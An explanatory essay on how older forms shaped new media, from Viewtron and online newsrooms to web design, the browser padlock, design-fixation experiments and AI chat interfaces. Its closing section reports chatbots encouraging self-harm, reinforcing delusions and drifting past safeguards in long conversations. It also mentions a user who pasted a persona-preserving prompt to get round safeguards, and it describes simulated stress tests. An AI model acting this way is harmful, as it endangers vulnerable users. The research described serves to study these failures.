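By 1985 Knight-Ridder was selling software that let people use Viewtron on a personal computer. Subscriptions then rose from about 3,000 to more than 20,000 in six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986), so the terminal had evidently put many people off. But the service still lost money, and the company closed it in March 1986 after reported losses of $50 million. Batten, by then Knight-Ridder's president, concluded that videotex was "not likely to be a threat to newspapers in the foreseeable future".

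Roger Fidler, who worked on Viewtron, thought its staff had misjudged what they were selling. In the Shorenstein Center's *An oral history of the epic collision between journalism and digital technology*, he recalls that people said in interviews that they wanted news, but usage records showed that email, online chat, auctions and games drove use of the service. Nearly everyone on the project saw Viewtron as an electronic newspaper that advertisers would pay for, and treated messages between subscribers as secondary. The newspaper people were not keen on a keyboard with letters, and got one only because AT&T insisted.

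Fidler was speaking after the internet had made email indispensable, which may have affected his memory, but a test from the time is consistent with his account. Between 1980 and 1982 the Associated Press and a group of newspapers sent their stories to subscribers of CompuServe, an early online service. News took up less than a tenth of the average household's time on the system, and one household in ten accounted for half of all the news reading.

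The newspaper group Times Mirror had a different experience with Gateway, a similar service in southern California. Its former managing editor writes in AJR's *The Videotex Debacle* (1994) that paying subscribers consistently rated news highest. About 60 per cent of them left every month, which the editor blames on bills that could pass $50 a month, tied-up telephone lines and advertisements that took too long to load. The editor had reason to favour news, but also criticises Gateway, calling it "about as interactive as a Renaissance fresco". Gateway did offer email, but it reached only about 2,000 subscribers, and email is of little use to people who know hardly anyone else who can receive it.

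French videotex became popular largely because people could write to each other. The French government gave terminals away and charged only for the services. In 1982 the technical manager of a Strasbourg newspaper wrote a program to help users online, and they discovered that they could also use it to talk among themselves. People all over France began dialling in, although the program had only a local telephone number. Other companies copied it, and messaging became one of the system's most popular features. *From Information to Communication*, an essay by the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, presents the French system as an example of how far a technology can differ from its theorists' predictions.

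Viewtron therefore had a designer effect, because its makers had data on what subscribers liked but still thought of the service as a newspaper. That probably wasn't why it failed. A slow service that needed a $600 terminal would have struggled whatever it offered, and the French success depended on free terminals as well as messages.

### Three online newsrooms

The World Wide Web removed the need for special terminals, and publishers rushed onto it. Nguyen reports in *The interaction between technologies and society* that 13,536 news sites had an offline parent in 2002, up from almost none in 1993, and describes the move as largely panic-stricken. Many of these sites carried little more than the printed stories, but some newspapers went much further.

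Boczkowski studied three such attempts for *Digitizing the news* (2005, first published in 2004). The technology section of the New York Times website published new material but kept much of the newspaper's way of choosing and editing it. He titled the chapter on it "Mimetic Originality". The Houston Chronicle's Virtual Voyager project let people follow reporters' journeys in words, pictures, sound and video. New Jersey Online's Community Connection let local groups publish their own pages.

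All three had access to much the same technology, so Boczkowski looks for the difference inside the newsrooms. The factors included how closely the online staff worked with the print newsroom, whether they thought their job was to select and edit what the public saw, and what kind of user they imagined. A team that imagines readers with slow connections and little skill will probably send them text, whereas one that sees them as possible authors will build publishing tools. The reviewer for Information Research found this treatment of users as co-authors the most appealing part of the book.

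Advertising offers a rival explanation. Print advertisements paid for most newsrooms, so a website that drew readers away from the printed paper could cost its owner more than it earned. Staff also had to fill the printed pages every night before they could do anything special for the web. These pressures explain why newspapers were cautious, but not why one tried multimedia while another gave its users publishing tools, since all of them depended on advertising. Newsroom organisation explains that difference better. However, Boczkowski chose his three cases because they differed, so they can't show how common each approach was.

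The timing also suggests that advertising is not the whole explanation. American newspapers' income from print advertising peaked in about 2005 and had fallen by more than half by 2012, so they had less and less to protect. Yet according to the Online Journalism Blog, news reports only began to look native to the web, with links, embedded video and mixed media, in 2014. Newspapers may have run out of money for programmers by the time they had a reason to change. In the introduction to a book on technology and journalism, Min likewise warns against explaining such changes by technology alone, and points to cultural, economic and organisational forces.

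It is unclear whether publishers should have kept online staff apart from print staff. *Webvergence in practice* (2013) cites studies that list physical isolation of online staff among the ways newspapers held back their websites. A separate team can escape the habits of print, but it loses easy access to the newspaper's reporters and budget.

### The Daily, 2011 to 2012

On 2 February 2011 Rupert Murdoch's News Corp launched The Daily, a newspaper made for Apple's iPad. The company said it had put $30 million into the launch. The Daily had a new newsroom of about 100 people, with no printed edition to protect and no old staff to retrain. At the launch, Xconomy's *Tablet Journalism* (2011) praised its video reports from the uprisings in Egypt, its animated illustrations and its large photographs, which readers could explore by zooming.

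The Daily worked like a printed newspaper in other ways. It came out in daily issues that covered everything from opinion to sport, and readers had to download the whole issue before opening it. *'The Daily' doomed by dull content and isolation* (Nakashima, 2012) reports that an issue could be as large as a gigabyte and take 10 or 15 minutes to download. Its articles had web copies, but The Daily deliberately gave people without an iPad no way to browse or comment on them. One of its columnists said it felt like "writing into the void".

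News Corp closed The Daily in December 2012, when it had about 100,000 subscribers and cost about $26 million a year to run. Poynter (2012) put the break-even point at nearly 500,000 subscribers paying $39.99 a year, but that looks optimistic. That many subscribers would have paid about $20 million a year, of which Apple took 30 per cent, so News Corp would still have needed about $12 million a year from advertisers.

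Felix Salmon, a financial journalist, blamed the iPad for the failure of *The Daily*. He argued in CJR that publications on it could not offer search or links to other stories as a website could, and noted that print people had been much more excited about the tablet than web people. The blogger John Gruber replied in Daring Fireball's *Why 'The Daily' Failed* (2012) that nothing prevented an iPad app from being fast and searchable. Gruber's technical argument is stronger, since apps on the same tablet could already be both. Gruber blamed poor software and a plan to put the twentieth-century newspaper in an "iPad wrapper". He thought business, entertainment and sports sections had made sense when a local paper was most people's only source of daily news, and that a good daily news app without them could run on $5 million a year.

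Gruber gives no budget to support his figure, and Murdoch wanted a large operation because he hoped to sell millions of subscriptions. Even so, The Daily's scope is better evidence than its closed app that News Corp was thinking in terms of a printed newspaper. News Corp had a good commercial reason to restrict articles to people who had paid, although the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal had compromised by letting everyone read a set number of articles free. News Corp had no such reason to pay for a general newspaper's full range of sections, because readers could get most of that material free elsewhere.

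### Pages of a fixed width

Text on a web page normally runs to the edge of the browser window and then starts a new line, so a plain page fits any screen. Most professional designers in the 1990s and 2000s instead gave each page and column a fixed width in pixels, the dots that make up a screen. A common page width was 960 pixels, which fitted the monitors of the time and let designers arrange columns as on a printed page.

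A page with a fixed layout works badly on a screen of a different size. The first iPhone's screen was 320 pixels wide. Its browser laid out an ordinary page as if the screen were 980 pixels wide and then shrank it to a third of its size, so text 12 pixels high appeared 4 pixels high. Readers had to zoom in and drag the page around to read it.

Fixed columns also work badly when a reader with poor sight enlarges the text. A 180-pixel column holds about 30 characters of 12-pixel type, but only about 15 if the reader doubles the size, which may leave room for only one or two words on a line. For years Internet Explorer on Windows, then the most popular browser, did not let readers enlarge text whose size the designer had set in pixels or points.

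The Australian software developer John Allsopp traced these habits to print in *Web pages aren't printed on paper* (1999) and, more fully, in *A Dao of Web Design*, published in *A List Apart* in 2000. Designers kept asking how to make a web page look identical on every computer. He replied that print designers control the size of a page only because paper cannot change, and that this is a limitation. A reader who finds the type too small, or a broadsheet too wide for a train seat, can do little about it.

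Allsopp also showed that designers could not have the control they wanted. A Macintosh of the time treated an inch as 72 pixels and Windows treated it as 96, so 9-point type, which is an eighth of an inch high, came out 9 pixels high on one and 12 on the other. He advised designers to leave ordinary text at the size the reader had chosen, make headings a certain percentage larger, and set margins and column widths as percentages too. He wanted to keep the lessons of printing that suited the web, and compared the rest to early television dramas with a narrator who described what viewers could already see.

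His advice on text size was easy to follow, but columns were harder. Suppose a designer replaces a 300-pixel column on a 960-pixel page with one that takes up 31.25 per cent of the window. In a 1,600-pixel window, the column is a comfortable 500 pixels wide. On a 320-pixel phone, it is 100 pixels wide and fits about 16 characters per line, which is too narrow to read comfortably. In *Fluid Layouts Are Now Viable*, the software designer Bernstein (2010) said he had always liked flexible pages but complained that they worked within a range of widths and broke down "ludicrously" outside it.

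Ethan Marcotte solved this in *Responsive Web Design* (*A List Apart*, 2010), which opens with a quotation from Allsopp. He combined columns that stretch, images that stretch with them, and media queries, which apply instructions only under stated conditions. A designer could now specify that three columns become one on any screen less than 480 pixels wide. His method became the industry standard within a couple of years, according to The History of the Web's *Responsive Web Design*.

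Part of the ten-year delay came from the available technology rather than the habit of copying print. Allsopp admitted in 2000 that browsers were unreliable in handling style sheets, the files that set a page's appearance. Major browsers began to support media queries only towards the end of the decade, and few people had phones that could show a full web page before 2007. Once both were available, designers moved quickly. The designer Jeffrey Zeldman recalls in *Responsive Web Design* (2011) that half the speakers at his 2009 conference in Seattle had noticed what media queries could do.

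Print habits still played some part. On the blog A Working Library, a designer admits finding it "nigh impossible to imagine" good typography without fixed columns until Marcotte's work showed otherwise. One person's account can't show how widespread the problem was, but Allsopp's readers had been asking him for years how to control the page.

The argument that copying print limited web pages is strongest for text size. In 2000, designers could have left the reader's text setting alone, but many fixed the size because they wanted the page to look as it did on their own screen. Clients who expected an exact copy of their brochure may have encouraged them. Fixed sizes made pages harder to read for people with poor eyesight.

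### The first browser was also an editor

Most people could read web pages but not change them, as with a printed page. But the first browser, which Tim Berners-Lee wrote in 1990 on a NeXT workstation at the physics laboratory CERN, was also an editor. A user could type into a page, select a few words and link them to another page. The browser could save only to files that the user could already reach directly, because the web did not yet have a working way to send a changed page back to a distant computer.

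Later browsers mostly left editing out, for practical reasons. The NeXT came with ready-made software for editing text, which programmers on other machines would have had to write themselves. CERN also wanted a browser that would run on almost any terminal, so the next one only displayed pages. Mosaic, which made the web popular in 1993, concentrated on showing text and pictures together. Letting people change pages on somebody else's computer also required a way to decide who could change what, and the web had no common system for that. Berners-Lee later thought that programmers saw a far bigger reward in helping millions of people to read than in helping groups to write together.

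Print separates authors from readers, which may have made a read-only browser seem complete. But from 1996 Netscape included a page editor with some versions of its browser. Wikis, which first appeared in 1995, let readers edit pages in an ordinary browser and saved the changes on the website's server. Wikipedia, which began in 2001, showed that this could work on a large scale. Browser makers therefore lost less by leaving out the editor than it might seem, since websites could supply one.

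### The padlock

In the 1990s the browser Netscape began showing a picture of a lock when a page used HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol. The lock meant that the connection was encrypted, so that someone else on the same network could not read or alter the page on its way, and that a recognised authority had confirmed that the website's address belonged to whoever was running it. It did not mean that this person was honest, and a fraudster who registered an address such as mybank-login.example could get a valid certificate for it. Victims would then see the same lock as on the real bank's site.

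A padlock on a door suggests that whatever is behind it is safe. The browser's lock icon showed only that the connection between the user and the website was protected, so a dishonest site could display it too. In a 2021 study by Google, which makes the Chrome browser, only 11 per cent of participants correctly understood the icon's precise meaning, according to a company statement quoted by 9to5Google. Google added that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, also showed the lock. The FBI had already warned the public in 2019, in words quoted in iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*: "Do not trust a website just because it has a lock icon".

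The lock also became less informative as more sites earned it. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reports that 14 per cent of leading sites supported HTTPS in 2013, while more than 95 per cent of page loads used it by 2023. These figures measure different things, but the increase was clearly large. A sign helps people tell honest sites from fraudulent ones only if it appears on one kind more often than the other. In an invented example where 14 per cent of honest sites and 1 per cent of fraudulent ones have a lock, seeing a lock multiplies the odds that a site is honest by 14. If 95 per cent of both kinds have one, the odds stay the same.

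Google had first addressed the opposite problem, that pages without encryption carried no warning. In Chromium Blog's *Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (2016), it admitted that Chrome's neutral sign for such pages "doesn't reflect the true lack of security". From January 2017 it labelled unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or credit card numbers as not secure, and it planned to extend the label to all unencrypted pages. Chromium Blog's *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* (2018) announced that Google would gradually remove the signs of safety as well, because people should expect the web to be safe by default and see a warning only when something is wrong.

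In September 2023, Chrome 117 replaced the lock with an icon of two sliders, a common symbol for settings. Google's research had also shown that many people never realised they could click the lock to see a site's permissions and other controls, according to the company's announcement as quoted on WebmasterWorld (2023).

The padlock is a clearer case of a user effect than the phone camera's shutter click, because people drew a false conclusion from it that could cost them money. Google's 11 per cent figure shows that people misunderstood the sign, but it doesn't measure how many gave a password to a thief as a result. Removing the lock won't stop these thefts on its own, because a phishing site with a valid certificate triggers no warning about its connection. Chrome has to recognise the site by other means, such as a list of known dangerous sites, and a new site may not be on the list yet.

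## Experiments on whether familiar examples limit designers and buyers, 1991 to the present

Laboratory experiments are the closest substitute for testing what Daimler would have built in 1886 if he had never seen a carriage. They cover design fixation, the tendency to copy an example along with its faults, and how buyers respond to the same product under two descriptions.

### The leaky coffee cup

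In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith published the first experiments on whether examples limit designers. They asked engineering students for ideas for a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people, or a cheap spill-proof coffee cup. Half the students first saw a drawing of a possible design. Smith reports in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas* that both groups produced equal numbers of designs, but the students who had seen the drawing were far more likely to use its features.

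Students who saw an example drawing also copied its faults. The drawing of a measuring cup lacked a necessary overflow device, and students who saw it tended to leave the device out too. The drawing of a coffee cup included a mouthpiece and a leaky straw. The experimenters pointed out both faults and banned straws and mouthpieces, but students who had seen the drawing still included them. Professional engineers copied from examples as well. Smith gives no percentages, so his account doesn't show how large the effect was.

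The instructions may have encouraged some of the copying. According to *Design fixation*, a later paper that proposes a cognitive model of the effect, the experimenters presented the drawing as a guide to the required format, so some students may have thought they were supposed to follow it. But that can't explain why students included straws in their designs after the experimenters had forbidden straws.

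Smith compares this behaviour to a series of puzzles by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, in which people use three jars to measure out a target amount of water. If jars A, B and C hold 8, 35 and 3 units and the target is 21, the solution is B − A − 2C, or 35 − 8 − 6. The same formula solves the next seven puzzles. It also solves the ninth, with jars of 14, 36 and 8 and a target of 6, but A − C gets there in one step and most people miss it. In the tenth, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the formula gives 42. Many people get stuck, although A − C gives 25. Smith argues that each use of an idea makes it easier to recall, so it crowds out other ideas.

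### When examples narrow ideas and when they improve them

Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, offer a less alarming explanation of why seeing an example can reduce the variety of people's ideas. People usually think of the most common solutions first, so an example that shows one of these leaves them with one fewer easy idea. Suppose most students would think of a roof rack, a boot rack and a tow-bar rack before anything unusual. A group that has already seen the roof rack has only two easy ideas left, so it may score lower for variety even if its imagination is unaffected.

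They also point out that designers may deliberately reuse a part that works so they can concentrate on the rest of the problem. Daimler may have done this when he bought a carriage body for his engine. Neither explanation shows why designers would copy a leaky straw that the instructions ruled out, so at least some of the copying was probably unintentional.

Designers seem to copy mostly from what they already know. Perttula and Liikkanen cite work by Terry Purcell and colleagues, who found fixation only when an example used principles from the designer's own field. In one of these comparisons, according to *Idea fixation in design*, mechanical engineering students became fixated but industrial design students did not.

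*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced fewer kinds of idea, and their ideas were closer to the examples. But their ideas were also more novel on average, and ideas closer to the examples tended to be better. The gains were largest when people saw few, uncommon examples, and a single uncommon example helped most. Sio and colleagues suggest that such an example leads people to search one unfamiliar area in depth instead of jumping between different kinds of solution. Copying it can then raise novelty, because few designers would have looked in that area.

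*Inspiration and fixation* reviewed 25 experiments with a similar design and found that they had manipulated 14 different variables and that their methods and results varied greatly. Researchers disagree about whether fixation is always a fault. According to *How Visualization Designers Perceive and Use Inspiration* (2025), the design scholar Nigel Cross thinks it need not be, because expert designers often behave much as fixated designers do.

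*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises several studies of online design contests, which provide evidence from outside the laboratory. When entrants can see the leading entries, average quality is higher but originality is substantially lower than when they can't. An industry in which every firm can study the leader's product is more like a contest with visible entries. After 1901, for example, buyers of close copies of the Mercedes got a better car than the Phoenix, but they had fewer kinds of car to choose from than if each firm had worked alone.

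### Warnings and other remedies

Warnings against fixation have had mixed results. *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation* (Neroni and Crilly, 2020) reports that Luchins cut the effect in his jar puzzles by about 55 per cent by telling people "don't be blind". Another team eliminated the copying of faults by asking people to avoid them. But Jansson and Smith's ban on straws did not work, and in a 1993 study people copied just as much after a warning that examples restrict creativity. One possible reason, which *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses, is that trying not to think of something can keep it in mind.

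Teaching may work better than a one-line warning. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, taught teams of master's students about fixation before they worked on Jansson and Smith's problems. These teams copied fewer features than the control group, but the experiment had only 12 teams.

Neroni and Crilly tested whether people resist fixation better after noticing it in themselves. One group solved jar puzzles and then learned whether they had missed the simpler answer. A second group read about fixation, and a third did only arithmetic. All three then looked for the shortest path through grids of letters. The first six grids had only a long solution, but the seventh also had a short one. On the seventh grid, 72 per cent of the first group still took the long path, compared with 94 per cent of those who had read about fixation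 and 92 per cent of the arithmetic group.

The demonstration helped, but nearly three-quarters of the people who received it still missed the short path. The researchers excluded 59 of their 168 participants for not completing the tasks properly, and solving a letter puzzle with one best answer is very different from designing a car.

Changing the example seems more reliable than warning people about it. In an earlier experiment by Perttula and a colleague, designers copied most from the most common examples, which fits the finding that uncommon ones help most. If that holds outside the laboratory, a carriage was close to the worst example for a carmaker, because it was the first thing anyone would think of. Smith also recommends taking a break and returning to the problem in a different setting.

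### Designers and image generators

An image generator can give a designer any number of examples, each shaped by the designer's own description. In a 2024 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, people who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied and less original designs than people who used Google Image Search or no aid, according to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025). The Midjourney users often imitated parts of the generated pictures. *FocusGen* (2026) adds that they had fewer ideas.

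The interface may be partly to blame. *FocusGen* points out that designers still control image generators mainly through written prompts, and argues that even tools that suggest variations rarely show designers a perspective they hadn't thought to look for. *IdeaBlocks* (2025) tested an interface that let graphic designers express and reuse the ways they wanted images to differ. In 20 minutes they generated 123 images on average, against 58 with the ordinary interface. More images don't guarantee more kinds of idea, but the result shows how much the controls can change how people use an image generator.

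Individual users may not notice any loss. In Doshi and Hauser's study of short stories, also summarised in *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, help from AI made each writer's work more creative, so each had a good reason to use it. But it also made the stories more alike, which left readers with less variety.

### A camera or a scanner

Familiar categories also affect buyers. Moreau, Markman and Lehmann (2001), in *What Is It?*, showed 128 American undergraduates two advertisements for a digital camera, the DX-250. Digital cameras were so new that none of the 40 students in a preliminary test had ever seen one. The advertisements had the same photograph and text, but one headline compared the product to a film camera and the other to a computer scanner. Each student saw the two in random order.

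The students then marked on a plan of an electronics shop where they would look for the DX-250. Among those who had seen only one advertisement, 74 per cent chose the camera department after the camera version and 32 per cent after the scanner version. Among those who had seen both, 59 per cent chose it if the camera version came first and 35 per cent if it came second. The first label therefore had more influence than the second.

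The students also chose which of three prints, from blurred (1) to sharp (3), matched the quality they expected. The average was about 1.8 among those who had classed the product as a camera and about 1.4 among those who had classed it as a computer accessory. Students who expected sharper pictures liked the product more. This evidence is weaker because it compares students by how they classed the product, not by which advertisement they happened to see first. Some may have called it a camera because they already expected good pictures.

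In a second experiment, with 83 students, each advertisement explained the comparison. The DX-250 took pictures like a camera and processed them like a scanner. The order of the advertisements no longer had a statistically significant effect on students who had seen both. The gap between the two orders was 26 percentage points, slightly wider than the 24 points in the first experiment, but a gap of that size is harder to tell from chance with fewer students.

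The students' expectations are better evidence that the explanation helped. Students who classified the product after one advertisement and then saw the other expected almost the same quality whether they had called it a camera (1.55) or a computer accessory (1.50). Saying exactly how a new product resembles an old one may therefore limit false conclusions. Halasz and Moran gave similar advice about computer analogies in 1982.

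The students had 45 seconds with each advertisement and never held the product. A buyer could correct a wrong guess about picture quality by printing one photograph, so a label probably matters more when faults are hard to see. Researchers have since varied the label in a similar way for managers who check the work of an "AI employee".

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested whether a metaphor could change people's opinions on policy. They wrote two versions of a short report about rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Both gave the same statistics, but one called crime a beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city. About three-quarters of those who read the beast version proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56 per cent of those who read the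 virus version. The rest mostly proposed social reforms. Few readers mentioned the metaphor when asked what had influenced them.

Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers could not reproduce the effect in the four experiments of *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version without a metaphor, and in two of the experiments they asked participants for their opinions before they read the report. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies, and reported that the effect reappeared once they took this into account.

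An effect that appears or disappears depending on such adjustments is probably small. It is also weaker evidence about products than the camera experiment, because the camera label suggested facts about the DX-250, such as its picture quality, while the word "beast" gave readers no new facts about Addison.

### From a one-hour task to an industry

*Creativity and fixation in the real world* (Crilly, 2019) points out that most of the evidence on fixation in designers comes from short tasks, usually with students. Participants in the early studies typically produced three or four ideas each, according to Perttula and Liikkanen. Carmakers had fifteen years between Daimler's carriage and the Mercedes, which should have weakened fixation. But engineers in one industry share the same training and study the same products, which might strengthen it. The experiments show that a known solution can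 limit a designer's ideas even after a warning, but they can't show how many years an industry loses as a result.

There are few cases from real projects, and some are little more than anecdotes. The engineer Michael French blamed the example of steam turbines for delaying one part of the gas turbine's design by almost a decade, but Crilly warns that nobody knows what data such stories are based on.

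Ron Hickman left a much fuller record of how he invented the Workmate, a folding workbench that sold in the tens of millions. The top of his first version was two wooden beams, with an ordinary vice attached to one of them. He then noticed that the beams could act as the jaws of a vice if one moved. But he abandoned the idea because it broke with convention and he did not expect others to accept it. His next prototype had two fixed beams with a third moving between them. He only later left out the separate vice, which made the bench lighter and cheaper. A laboratory test that counts ideas would have recorded a success as soon as he thought of the moving beam, and missed the period when he resisted it.

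Industrial designer Kenneth Grange found a clearer case when he worked on a new train whose locomotives and carriages would stay permanently coupled. The locomotive design still had buffers, which are used to push separate carriages around a yard. This train would never do that, and the buffers made it less streamlined. The manufacturer's chief engineer admitted that the company, which had previously built locomotives and carriages separately, had overlooked this. Grange had the buffers removed. Neither cost nor law had kept them in the design, so they meet all four parts of the test.

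## AI as a chat partner, from ELIZA to 2026

The experiments on design fixation lasted about an hour, but chatbots let researchers look for the same effect across an industry. Since late 2022, most companies have presented their general-purpose AI systems as chat partners, and many of their safety controls also work on one message at a time.

### ELIZA and ChatGPT

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the first well-known chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966. A person typed a sentence at a terminal that resembled an electric typewriter, and the program typed one back. It looked for keywords, split the sentence around them and put the pieces into a stock reply. For example, if someone typed that they needed some help, it could reply, "What would it mean to you if you got some help?" The best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, who can answer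 a statement with a question without knowing anything about the subject.

Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) cites ELIZA as an early sign that a few cues in language can lead people to see intelligence and emotion in a machine.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had offered its GPT-3 language models since 2020, partly through a web page where people typed the beginning of a text and the model continued it. To get a question answered, a user often had to write something that an answer would naturally follow, such as a list of earlier questions and their answers.

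ChatGPT still works by continuing a text. When a person sends a message, the software adds it to a transcript that marks who wrote what, and the model generates the next entry. OpenAI trained the model on example conversations so that this entry would read as a helpful reply. Turn-taking is therefore a format added to a more general system. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it was already selling an alternative to this format.

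### What the chat window copies

So and colleagues list the features that chat windows took from messaging and social media apps, including turns, blinking dots, pauses for "thinking" and text that appears gradually. They argue that chat windows use such cues to present the system as an equal partner and mention its differences from a person only in small print. In January 2026 ChatGPT greeted users with "Where should we begin?" Anthropic's chatbot Claude used the smallest type on the screen for its notice that it was AI and could make mistakes.

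Some of these features do more than imitate. A language model produces its reply in small pieces, so showing each piece as it comes lets people start reading sooner. The result looks like typing whether or not the designers intend it. Designers copied the typing dots, but the pauses that So and colleagues call artificial are often real, because a model that works through a problem before answering takes time.

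The small-print disclaimer is a weaker feature because, like the browser padlock, it appears beside good and bad alike.

The chat form can also change how people regard the same software. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) built three AI writing programs with identical functions: an agent to chat with, a tool with controls, and a program that worked as if by magic. They gave 18 writers one program each and interviewed them. The chat version led writers to think more about the AI's contribution of ideas, while the tool version changed where they expected to have control. The interviews suggest that the form affects users, but there were too few to measure the effect.

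### The case for chat

A text box accepts a question about tax, a request for a poem or a page of code to correct, and people can use it in ways its makers never thought of. By contrast, the writing program Squibler has a slider for the amount of dialogue in a story, which works only for stories and exists only because somebody foresaw the need. A text box is also cheap to build, and a company can keep it when it replaces the underlying model. Most people have sent text messages, so they need little training. The main drawback in everyday use is that an empty box doesn't show what the system can do.

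Conversation also makes it easy to correct a misunderstanding. A person who gets a poor answer can explain what was wrong, ask for a simpler version or ask for the reasons behind the answer. Gentner and Nielsen wanted much the same for their Anti-Mac interface in 1996.

Some people benefit from the conversation itself. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a chatbot built on generative AI. Their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, but many people who turn to a chatbot can't see a therapist quickly either.

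### Safety controls for single messages

On 26 August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI described its safeguards in *Helping people when they need it most*. Since early 2023 it had trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with sympathy. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, blocked replies that broke the rules. If someone expressed suicidal intent, the model was supposed to refer them to a hotline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain.

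These controls mostly apply to one reply at a time, although the model can take earlier messages into account. Among the few exceptions, ChatGPT suggested a break during very long sessions, and OpenAI staff reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others.

A single reply is convenient to control because software can hold it back before anyone sees it. Checking more text also takes more computation. In a conversation of 200 messages of 300 words each, a filter that reads each message once processes 60,000 words, while one that rereads the whole conversation after every message processes about 6 million.

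Researchers have mostly tested single replies too. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, write that most automated tests put a fixed set of questions to a chatbot and judge one answer to each. Asking every model the same questions makes them easy to compare, but it doesn't show how a model would answer after a hundred other messages.

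The chat format made the message an obvious unit to check, but companies had other reasons to choose it. Social media companies already moderated posts one at a time, and a company that wanted cheap, fast checks might have checked one item at a time whatever its product looked like.

### Harm that builds up over weeks

OpenAI admitted in the same August 2025 statement that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against those safeguards. A few weeks earlier, in the post that introduced the break reminders, OpenAI had admitted that its GPT-4o model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

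Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose each reply has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful. The chance of getting at least one harmful reply is then about 1 per cent over ten replies and 63 per cent over a thousand.

Moore and colleagues examined 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some of them had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample themselves. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This doesn't show that romantic messages prolonged the conversations, since people already attached to a chatbot probably talk to it for longer.

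The researchers read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal and confirmed that 69 were. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 per cent. The participants had volunteered because something had gone wrong, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the chatbot responds in these ways to other users.

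Some of the harm also carried over between conversations. One participant asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into several new conversations. Even a control that checks a whole conversation would cover only part of such a history.

Simulations allow a fairer comparison between chatbots without putting anyone at risk. Weilnhammer and colleagues had an AI model play users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. The model held 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges with nine chatbots, and a second model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users prone to mania or psychosis.

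The researchers' proposed explanation is that a supportive reply can be harmless once and harmful when repeated. For example, a chatbot that agrees that a coincidence seems meaningful may please most people, but repeated agreement could strengthen a delusion in someone prone to psychosis. A filter that judges each reply alone would probably miss this. However, the AI that played the users had instructions to provoke failures, so some of the rise in scores may come from growing pressure and not from the length of the conversation.

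The same experiment suggests that the chat form alone doesn't explain the concerning replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score, and scored 1.9 when the researchers replaced the simulated user and the judge with an OpenAI model. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except xAI's Grok. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one, the chatbot's replies remained less concerning for at least five more exchanges. But ten exchanges are far fewer than some of Moore's participants had in a day, so a good score doesn't show that a model stays safe for weeks.

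Other researchers have begun to measure when and how chatbots fail during a conversation. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated patient starts with everyday worries and gradually makes riskier requests, while the researchers record the turn at which the chatbot first oversteps a boundary. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) reports on 32,555 conversations between simulated teenagers and 18 chatbots. Because the conversations continued past the first answer, the study could measure what happened when the simulated teenager objected. Failures over diagnosis, medication and substance misuse then rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots, unless they had instructions written for teenage users.

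OpenAI has since changed its controls. A week after its August statement, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before replying. The Decoder later reported OpenAI's figure that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 per cent reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. At that rate, up to one reply in twenty in such conversations could still fall short.

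In May 2026 OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that context can matter as much as a single message. ChatGPT now uses "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that a separate model writes and that carry over between conversations. Rereading a few lines takes much less computation than rereading months of messages. The notes also give OpenAI a record of some users' worst moments, though it limits how long it keeps them and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

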